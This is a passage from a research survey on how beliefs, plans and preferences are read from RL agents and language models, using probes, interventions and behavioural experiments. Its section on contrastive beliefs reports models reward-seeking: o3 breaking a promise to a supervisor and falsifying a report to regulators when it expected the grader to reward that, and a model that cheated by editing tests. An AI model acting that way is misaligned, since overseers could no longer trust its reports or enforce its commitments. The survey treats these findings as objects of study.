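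Interventions can also show how much a network relies on each thing it represents. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined IRIS, a network that learns to simulate games such as Breakout. Probes could read both the paddle and the ball from the network's activations, but shifting the activations along the probe's direction for the paddle changed the network's predictions about 16 times as much as an equally strong shift for the ball.

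### Beliefs in an agent's memory

Guo and colleagues recovered beliefs from networks that they had trained to predict observations, which left open what training on reward would do. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks only to estimate the value of each action. Recurrent networks carry a list of activations, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. Lambrechts and colleagues compared these hidden states with the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give.

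In one task, the agent sees a sign at the start of a 50-step corridor showing which way the treasure lies, and has to remember it until the crossroads at the far end. There are 102 combinations of position and treasure location, so a hidden state that identified the right one every time would carry log₂ 102, or 6.67, bits of information about the belief. Researchers estimated the actual amount by training another network to tell genuine pairs of hidden state and belief from mismatched ones. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

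Across training, agents with more information about the belief tended to earn more reward. The correlation was 0.82 in this maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in four other tasks. In one of those tasks the agent sometimes moved at random, and in another it crossed a mountain with only a noisy altitude reading.

Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that drifted at random and did not affect the reward. During training, the hidden states came to carry more information about the position and the treasure and less about the irrelevant variables. But with four irrelevant variables in the maze, the hidden state still held more bits about them than about the relevant variables, because there was much more to know about the irrelevant ones.

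This is good evidence that training on reward can leave a belief in the activations, although these experiments included no interventions. The measure also counts information in any form, however scrambled, so 6.5 bits does not mean that a person could easily read the belief. The agents also had to estimate values, which requires knowing how far away the treasure is, because distant rewards count for less. An agent that only has to choose good actions could walk until it recognised the crossroads, and would need to remember little besides the sign. A policy trained without value estimates might therefore keep a less detailed belief.

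In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained a recurrent agent to find food and water and avoid predators on a grid of 96 by 96 squares. A decoder could predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from its hidden state. They take this as a sign of planning, since they had not trained the agent to predict the future. But its future position would also be predictable if it only remembered which patch of food it was heading for. They had also trained it to report its current position, so reward alone may not explain how well its memory tracks space.

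A decoded belief can help explain a bad choice. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded a rough map from the activations of a language model as it moved through a grid, including where it located itself and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. If the map has the goal in the wrong place, a move away from the real goal may reflect that mistaken belief rather than a strange preference.

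### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban well without having been given a model of the game. The agent's network has three recurrent layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 activations for each of the 64 squares on the board.

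They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". A probe has only 160 weights, 32 per answer, and receives the activations for a single square, so it can hardly compute a route by itself. The probes did far better than baselines that received the raw board. Giving them the surrounding squares as well barely helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for each square at that square.

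The decoded directions form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and saw some change when a wall blocked them. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate.

To test whether the agent used the plans, they built 200 levels in which the agent could walk by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction where the long one began. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. They compared this with adding random weights of a similar size:

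| Layer | Agent takes long path | With random weights | Box takes long route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights matter as a comparison because almost any disturbance on the short path might drive the agent off it. Some random sets worked well, but the probes' weights worked much more often.

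Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar agent's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead, and that the agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located the plan without probes. They looked through the network's channels, which are sets of activations with one value for each square, and found that 59 of the 96 channels across its three layers carry the plan. For example, a high value for a square in one of the "push right" channels means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

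When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory held in those 59 channels, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory in the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% when they used a probe. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases and using a probe in 20.7%. They explain that the probes had put some of their weight on channels that were only correlated with the plan. They could not label 21 of the channels.

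They also traced how the weights build the plan. The network applies small grids of weights at every square. These copy a high activation to the next square in the direction of movement, which extends a route one step at a time. Targets start routes, and obstacles add negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

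In this network, the weights that extend routes contain something like a belief about how moves change positions, and the weights that start routes at targets contain something like a preference for those targets. Nobody designed the network to keep the two separate. Using what they had learned, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, which let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

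The agent's behaviour shows a preference for short routes, but its plan channels contain no record of each route's length, even though training penalised it 0.1 for every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because a shorter route usually connects a box to a target first. The researchers could exploit this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

Sokoban policies are easier to read than most because their activations are laid out like the board, so a researcher knows where to look. In policies that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements, a quantity such as the gripper's action may be spread over several activations. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to separate such quantities, then fixes one at a large value to see whether the policy uses it.

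All this takes skilled labour, though AI may soon do more of it. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, but no internet access. On average, the team recovered 8.33 of the original paper's 11 main findings. That paper may have been in the underlying models' training data, but other research systems built on some of the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings, so memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The team was better at finding suitable probes than at designing interventions, and it missed that the Sokoban agent plans from both ends.

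### A goal in a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference in a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is somewhere else, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner, which is a case of goal misgeneralisation.

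The researchers first tried to predict from the maze's layout whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. In about 5,000 mazes, they found the fork where the paths to the two goals split. They then fitted a logistic regression to three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the path length from the fork to the cheese. The regression predicted the agent's choice correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so the choice between the two goals depends partly on the maze. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese still mattered after they controlled for path length, as if nearby cheese attracts the agent even when the path to it is long.

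Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, and in 11 of them the high values follow the cheese. To test these 11 channels, they replaced the activations with ones recorded in a different maze. If the channels affect the agent's choices only by showing where the cheese is, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely action at the parting square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places and in 11% when it was in the same place. Since the swap had some effect even when the cheese was in the same place, the channels must carry something besides its position.

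The replacement activations came from real mazes, so this test avoids the problem of the impossible total in the two-door example. Next, in a cruder test, they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn, and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps on the direct path to it. This averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

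Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either, so the network must also track the cheese outside the 11 channels. An engineer who erased those channels to remove the goal would leave some of it in place.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal, but an agent that wanted cheese and falsely believed the cheese was at the edited square would behave the same way. The edit changes where the agent looks for cheese, but not what makes it seek cheese rather than the corner. In the two-door task, this would be like changing *q* and leaving *r* as it was. To find the preference, a researcher would need to find what determines how strongly the agent favours the cheese over the corner, and in a network like the two-door unit, the strength of that preference may be combined with a belief.

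### Blinding an agent to hazards

Unlike an edit to the activations, an edit to the weights doesn't have to be repeated for every observation. In 2020, researchers studied a network that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent avoids hazards to reach a coin. They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a hidden layer raises or lowers an output, to find features that detected coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They then edited the weights by hand to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures due to enemies hardly changed.

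As with the cheese, the edit was incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them. The edited agent failed less often with visible buzzsaws, so it must still have been detecting some.

"Understanding RL Vision" reports finding interpretable features only in networks trained on many different levels of the video game CoinRun. It therefore proposes the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the interpretable features detected objects. Two researchers scored the features of networks without knowing how many levels each had trained on. On average, they judged 20% of features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000.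 Completion of new levels also rose, from about 63% for networks trained on 100 levels to about 99% for those trained on 100,000.

The scores were very subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%. The group called the hypothesis "highly unproven", but it is plausible. A two-door agent has to estimate *p* separately only if it moves between different houses. Similarly, a network trained on a few levels can memorise them without representing a buzzsaw as such.

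Changing the observation is easier than changing the network, and it can still reveal what the network has learned. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They took situations from the game, added or removed a diamond and an iron pickaxe, and recorded the value the network predicted. The agent needs the pickaxe to collect a diamond. The predicted value was highest with both present in 95.61% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from a random ordering.

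A single value mixes expectation with reward, but a comparison like this one can separate them because the diamond is worth the same reward throughout and only the chance of collecting it changes. Naderi and colleagues also found that 69% of episodes ended with the agent walking into lava, usually from a situation whose predicted value was negative. The reward function subtracted 0.1 for each point of health lost but nothing for death by lava, and adding a penalty of 2 for dying stopped the behaviour. The value network guides the policy's training but does not choose actions, and the policy may have learned something slightly different.

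### When later layers override a plan

Finding a mechanism and showing that it affects the output may not be enough to predict what a policy does. Leela Chess Zero is the strongest neural chess engine. Its policy network has 15 layers and, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), about 109 million parameters. Earlier research had shown that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer straight to the part of the network that selects moves, to see which move the network would play if it stopped at that layer.

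Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer chose the winning move but the full network did not. Probes and interventions showed that the network looked ahead in these positions much as it does in puzzles it solves. But 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The late layers gave more weight to safe features of a position, such as king safety. When the researchers steered the activations against these features, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

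There is evidence that the network knows which move wins. In 97% of the puzzles, another of its outputs, which predicts who will win, rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose. It is less certain that the network chose its move because it prefers to play safe. Quiet moves are usually better than sacrifices, so this apparent preference may be a second, cruder belief about which moves tend to work. Steering shows that the late layers cause the mistake, but it would have the same effect whether the network was acting on a preference or a belief.

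## The case for inferring beliefs and preferences from behaviour

On the behavioural view, an agent's beliefs and preferences are whatever best explains its choices, so an engineer should measure them by changing the agent's situation and watching what it does. The same experiment works on a decision tree, a network whose weights are secret, or a person. It also captures everything that affects the choice, whereas a probe may find a plan that later layers override, as happened in the chess network.

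Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose. This approach, called revealed preference, assumes that people choose rationally, but people also make mistakes. Someone who misses a train may have wanted to catch it, so an observer who sees only the behaviour needs some way to distinguish mistakes from preferences.

### Any preference can fit any policy

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this difficulty is general. It describes an agent by a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything else about the agent, including its skill, biases and false beliefs. The observer has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce the agent's policy. The paper assumes that the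 observer already knows exactly how the world works and what the agent does in every state, so further observation cannot help.

The proof takes one line. For any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy, so every reward function fits. The agent that always opens the right-hand door, for example, has at least these three explanations:

- It wants nothing. Its reward is zero whatever happens, and its planner opens the right-hand door regardless.
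- It wants to open the right-hand door for its own sake. That action has a reward of 1 and any other has 0, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It hates opening the right-hand door, which has a reward of −1, but its planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such explanations degenerate. None of them mentions prizes, yet all three fit the agent's behaviour perfectly.

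Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Applying a planner to a reward function produces the policy and takes very little code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The degenerate explanations consist of the policy plus a line or two, such as a loop that finds the largest reward, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

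The explanation a person would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of every such bias. This part of the argument is qualitative, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its conclusion a conjecture.

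Their argument about opposite preferences is firmer. Suppose a planner and a reward function together fit a policy. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before using them, the new pair fits the policy equally well. The two reversals add almost nothing to the length of the program, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish an agent that pursues prizes skilfully from one that wants to avoid prizes and gets every decision exactly wrong.

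Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and cannot get these from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes.

An engineer can infer a trained policy's preferences more easily than an observer can infer a stranger's, because the engineer knows the training reward. A policy that collects many prizes after being rewarded for them over millions of training steps is unlikely to be trying to avoid them. But it is still an assumption that the policy prefers what it was rewarded for, and goal misgeneralisation shows that this assumption can be wrong in detail. The remaining ambiguity between beliefs and preferences matters to someone who wants to correct the agent's beliefs, or who has watched it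 in only some of the situations it will face.

### Rewards that share an optimal policy

Preferences can be ambiguous even when the agent makes no mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and most of its methods assume that the agent acts optimally or nearly so. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two kinds of ambiguity that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had already distinguished in 2016. One is harmless because it doesn't affect the agent's order of preference. If the agent on the sand received a reward of 2 for each step there instead of 1, its behaviour and its order of preference would stay the same.

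The other arises when rewards that really differ make the same actions best in one environment. With *p* = 0.5, any *r* from 0.25 to 4 makes the two-door agent follow its cue. Watching the agent in other environments can resolve this. Suppose we take away the cue and move the agent between houses, and it knows how often the prize is on the left in each. An agent with *r* = 3 opens the left door only where *p* is above 3/4, while an agent with *r* = 0.5 opens it wherever *p* is above 1/3. In a house with *p* = 0.6, only the second agent opens the left door.

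This works only if the agent's beliefs are accurate. Suppose an agent expects the prize on the left one time in six, although in its house the prize is there half the time. It always opens the right-hand door, even after a cue for the left. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the true frequency must conclude that *r* is at least 4, because an agent with that knowledge and a smaller *r* would follow the cue. The observer has recorded a mistaken belief as a preference, as happens when someone rewrites an existing agent in terms of active inference.

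Many methods allow for mistakes by assuming that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses actions with probabilities given by a softmax over their values, so better actions are more likely. Occasional mistakes then have little effect on the inference. But a false belief causes the same mistake every time, which makes the mistake look like a preference.

### Announcing the prize

An experimenter can learn more by taking control of one of the two quantities. Let there be no cue, and before each trial let the experimenter announce how much a prize behind the right-hand door is worth, with the left-hand prize still worth 1. The agent opens the left door as long as *p* exceeds *r*(1 − *p*), so as the experimenter raises *r*, it changes doors at

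*r* = *p*/(1 − *p*)

An agent that expects the prize on the left one time in six changes doors at 0.2, while an agent that thinks the two sides equally likely changes at 1. The experimenter has measured each agent's belief without looking inside it, and distinguished two beliefs that could correspond to the same bias in the single unit.

The measurement relies on the agent valuing the prize at its announced worth. Suppose an agent with *p* = 1/2 values a right-hand prize at five times what the experimenter announces. When the experimenter says 0.2, the prize is worth 1 to this agent, so it also changes doors at 0.2. In general, an agent that multiplies the announced worth by *k* changes doors at *p*/((1 − *p*)*k*), and the experiment reveals only the value of the whole fraction.

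Further experiments can help tell the two agents apart. Suppose the right-hand prize has always been a jewel and the left-hand prize a coin. The experimenter now swaps them, so that the left door may hide a jewel of announced worth *r* and the right door a coin worth 1. The agent that expects the prize on the left one time in six will not open the left door until *r* exceeds 5. If the other agent overvalues jewels, it will open the left door as soon as *r* exceeds 0.2, so the swap distinguishes the two. But if the other agent overvalues anything behind the right-hand door, it will also wait until *r* exceeds 5.

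To tell those two agents apart, the experimenter has to change a belief instead of a prize. The experimenter could show both agents a long record in which the prize was on each side equally often. In the original arrangement, the agent that had the false belief would then change doors at 1, while the agent with the unusual preference would still change at 0.2. This assumes that both agents learn correctly from the record.

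The agent also has to be able to respond when an experimenter announces what a prize is worth. The single unit receives only the cue, and the CartPole policy receives only four measurements, so neither has an input for such an announcement.

### Learning what an agent expects from the goals it chooses

This experiment is more powerful with agents that accept instructions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give an agent a choice between two goals and vary how hard each one is. The agent's choice shows which goal it treats as more achievable, and the point where it switches reveals a probability.

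Their method can be illustrated with the agent that lives on sand and hard ground. When it tries to move from the hard ground, it reaches the sand with probability 0.8, a figure that the experimenter does not know. The agent starts on the sand, and the experimenter tells it to achieve either of these:

- Move now, and then succeed at most *k* times in ten attempts to get from the hard ground to the sand.
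- Stay now, and then succeed more than *k* times in ten such attempts.

The agent cannot affect how many of the ten attempts succeed, so it should choose the likelier result, and its first action reveals which one it chose. With *k* = 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 32%, so a good agent stays, but with *k* = 8, the chance of at most eight is 62%, so it moves. A switch at eight out of ten suggests a success probability of around 0.8. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the experimenter obtains a complete model of how the world changes.

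Richens and colleagues prove how accurate that model must be. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the whole state and does not act at random. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence of sub-goals. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. If *P* is the true probability of some result, the estimate is then wrong by at most

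√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21. For *P* = 0.8 and an agent that achieves half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5), the bound is 0.18. With a hundred attempts, it falls to 0.057. Even a rather poor agent therefore reveals accurate probabilities if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. With a hundred attempts, the bound for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.0045, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen at all.

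By contrast, Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its actions reveals nothing about these probabilities. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. In the announced-prize experiment, the size of the prize makes up for this, because even a single choice then depends on how likely the agent thinks each side is.

They tested the method, in a simplified form, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. These were the average errors:

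| Steps of experience | Goals of depth up to 10 | Goals of depth up to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

Longer goals reduced the error much more for the experienced agents, probably because most of the inexperienced agents' remaining error came from what they had learned. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the error still shrank at about the predicted rate as goal depth increased.

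However, each of these agents already contained an explicit world model and planned with it. The method had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that choices can reveal an existing model, but not how well the method would work on a network that had learned from reward alone. The theorem does apply to such a network if it performs well enough on enough goals.

The theorem recovers facts about the world because it assumes that the agent is competent, and a competent agent must have the facts roughly right. But an engineer usually wants to know what the agent believes, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues point out that we can instead assume the agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to its own world model. The same procedure then recovers that model. If the agent wrongly gave itself an even chance of reaching the sand, it would change its choice at *k* = 5,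 and an engineer who knew the true figure would see the mistake.

In traditional decision theory, Leonard Savage's representation theorem derives an agent's beliefs and preferences from its choices, but it requires a ranking of all the available actions and a strict kind of rationality that, according to Richens and colleagues, most current AI systems lack. Their method needs only the agent's favourite action and tolerates some errors.

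However, the method takes the agent's preferences as given. An agent that disliked leaving the sand might still stay at *k* = 8 for that reason, and the experimenter would mistakenly conclude that it was too optimistic about the ground. The secret preference in the announced-prize experiment causes the same problem.

### Agents that act at random or cannot see everything

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. For the theorem to apply, such an agent has to achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. Exactly one of the two results will occur, so an agent that tossed a coin between them would succeed half the time. That is always at least half of the best possible rate, yet the agent's choices would be no evidence of what it expects.

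Cifuentes also shows that the result holds when the agent cannot see the whole state, and even when every state looks the same to it, so that it never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals describe the true states and set no deadline. The agent only has to know at the start which result is more likely. After its first action, it can wander at random and will eventually make all ten attempts without noticing.

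This limits the extension's usefulness for ordinary tasks. Cifuentes points out that if the goals described what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked alike could achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the world, and that penalising delay might also break the result. The method also recovers only beliefs about how the world changes, not beliefs about the present situation, such as which door hides the prize after a particular cue.

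A third improvement makes the goals simpler. The either-or goal for ten attempts has to cover all 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure, but Cifuentes needs only two sequences, one of all successes and one of all failures. The agent on the hard ground could choose between succeeding *r* times in a row and failing once. If the true probability of success is 0.8, seven successes in a row have a probability of 0.21 and one failure has 0.20, so the agent chooses the successes. Eight in a row have a probability of only 0.17, so it chooses the failure. From these two choices alone, an experimenter could work out that the probability of success lies between 0.797 and 0.812.

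If a policy accepts no goals, an experimenter can vary only its environment. *IV-Posterior* (López-Guevara, Burke and colleagues, 2020) ran two fixed robot policies in simulation under many conditions and estimated which conditions led to high reward. The policy that picked up a puck worked best when the puck was not too heavy, and the policy that pushed it worked best when the puck was short, because there was an obstacle in the box. Using these estimates to choose between the policies earned more reward than choosing at random. The estimates describe where a policy works, not what it believes, because the pushing policy would fail with a tall puck whether or not it expected a short one.

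### Fixing beliefs to expose preferences

The announced-prize experiment controls what the agent values to measure what it believes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) do the reverse with language models. They test whether a model does what its users and developers want, or whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, both kinds of model behave the same way.

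Højmark and colleagues train the model to believe that the grader rewards something else. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, written as if this were true, and continue the model's training on them. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to copy. If the model were only told in its instructions what the grader rewards, it might not believe it, or might recognise a test and act to look good.

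Teaching a model a single new belief is not enough to identify its preferences. Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a similar inference in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions.

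The researchers therefore instil two opposing beliefs at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the opposite. Their measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second

The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader, −100 for one that always followed users, and zero for one that ignored both.

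To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps matched whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's leaning. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, against 33 for the original model.

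They then studied OpenAI's o3 at several stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the job without it. This is how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
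|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought the grader would reward honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report to regulators. As training went on, the model also sided with the grader more often on coding style, while its choices between users, leadership and European law changed much less.

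All this assumes that the documents change the intended beliefs and nothing else that matters. But both early copies broke the promise much less often than the early model had before it learned from the documents, so the documents had some other effect. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. The subtraction removes a side effect only if it is the same in both copies. Flaws in the documents are a poor explanation for why the gap grew during training, since the researchers used the same documents at each stage.

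It is harder to be sure that the belief was active when the model made its choice. In some tasks, the models rarely recalled what they had learned from the documents, even though they could repeat it when asked directly. A small gap may mean that the model cares little about the grader, or only that it did not recall the belief during the task. Højmark and colleagues accept that a result of zero from a new model would be hard to interpret.

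A large gap also doesn't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. The model may want approval for its own sake, or it may want something else and believe that approval will protect it, for instance by preventing further changes to its goals. The measure is designed to count both as reward-seeking. To separate them, an engineer would have to change the model's beliefs about what approval leads to and measure the gap again.

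The method is hard to apply to a policy that only plays games or solves mazes, because such a policy cannot learn from documents. An engineer could train it further in an environment with different probabilities, but training on reward may change its preferences along with its beliefs, and in the two-door unit both changes would alter the same bias. Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem because their extra training only teaches the model to predict text, without rewarding actions.

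### The assumption each method needs

Each of these methods can measure beliefs or preferences only by assuming something about the other:

| Method | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Preferences | The agent's beliefs are accurate, and it chooses optimally or makes only random mistakes |
| Announced prizes | Beliefs | The agent values each prize at its announced worth |
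| Choices between goals (Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes) | Beliefs about how the world changes | The agent wants to achieve the stated goals, and chooses nearly as well as its own world model allows |
| Contrastive beliefs (Højmark and colleagues) | Whose wishes the model follows | The documents instil the intended beliefs, and have no other effect that differs between the copies |

An experimenter can check one of these assumptions only by making another. For example, the record of past prizes reveals an agent's secret preference if we assume that the agent learns normally. Agreement among several experiments makes a strange explanation less plausible but never rules it out, because a degenerate planner can fit any list of results.

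Evidence from inside the network can help separate an agent's beliefs from its preferences. Suppose an agent changes doors at 0.2, and probes and interventions show that it acts on an even chance that the prize is on the left. Its low switching point must then come from how it values the prizes. This inference works only if the network represents the probability separately from the value, which there is some reason to expect if the announced prizes vary during training.

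## What readable policies cost in performance and what people gain from them

An engineer can tell what a readable policy will do next by reading it, without probes or experiments. This is useful only if the policy performs about as well as a network and people can follow it. Researchers have often measured performance, but they have much less often tested whether people understand the policies.

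### Balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft

On the simplest tasks, a readable policy performs almost as well as a neural network. On CartPole, the tree that Silva and colleagues trained with soft splits and then hardened averaged 499.5 out of 500, and their network averaged 500. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied trained networks into trees for ten tasks. In one of these, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the tree averaged −102 and the network −101.

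Landing a simulated spacecraft is harder. A landing counts as a success if it scores at least 200, and three studies disagree about whether networks do better:

| Study | Readable policy | Its average score | Network's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Hardened tree with at most 32 leaves | −88 | 88 |
| Guo and colleagues | Python program of 59 lines | 144 | 214 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Tree with at most 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 |

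The results disagree partly because the networks differ, with scores from 88 to 214 on versions of the same task. The tree in the last row beat a network that scored well short of 200. Ringer and Tokic suggest that this network had overfitted and that the tree, a simpler copy, generalised better. In the first row, the loss came from hardening the soft tree, which had scored 98, slightly more than the network.

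The program in the middle row came from *Code Evolution for Control*, in which a language model wrote and revised the code. The program and the network each used about a million simulator steps. The network had the higher average score, but the program landed successfully in 70% of episodes, compared with the network's 60%. If the successful 70% of its episodes scored at least 200, the other 30% averaged at most 12, so the program did badly when it failed. Guo and colleagues scored each program on ten episodes during the search, and in a test of that length the difference in success rates would be a single landing.

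The budgets were also equal only in simulator steps. The program needed about 200 calls to GPT-4o, a 2024 language model already trained on a great deal of text about control. With about 45 calls, the same method averaged a score of 67 and a success rate of 40%. A newer language model might do better.

### Robots with many joints

Simulated robots are a harder test because the policy has to set several motors at once. Wabartha and Pineau tested policies that choose one of a few linear formulas at each step. An ordinary network trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for such tasks, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.85 for the policy with 64 formulas and 0.81 for the one with 8. The gap was larger when a four-legged robot had to navigate mazes. All the readable versions needed more training than the network and failed more often, and of these only the one with 64 formulas did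 well in every maze.

These figures understate how much performance a fully readable policy loses, because a large network still chooses the formula. In *SMOSE*, Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2025) replaced that network with more linear formulas. Each of eight sub-policies has its own scoring formula, and the sub-policy with the highest score controls the robot for that step. They trained this policy and several networks with SAC for a million steps each. The small networks below have about as many weights as the readable policy, at most 3,800, and the large ones have about 70,000.

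| Robot | Readable policy | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (two legs) | 4,224 | 4,021 | 4,358 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 2,816 | 3,224 | 2,636 |
| Ant (four legs) | 3,245 | 4,894 | 5,255 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 7,310 | 8,992 | 11,810 |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | −5.5 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
| Swimmer (jointed snake) | 45 | 72 | 69 |

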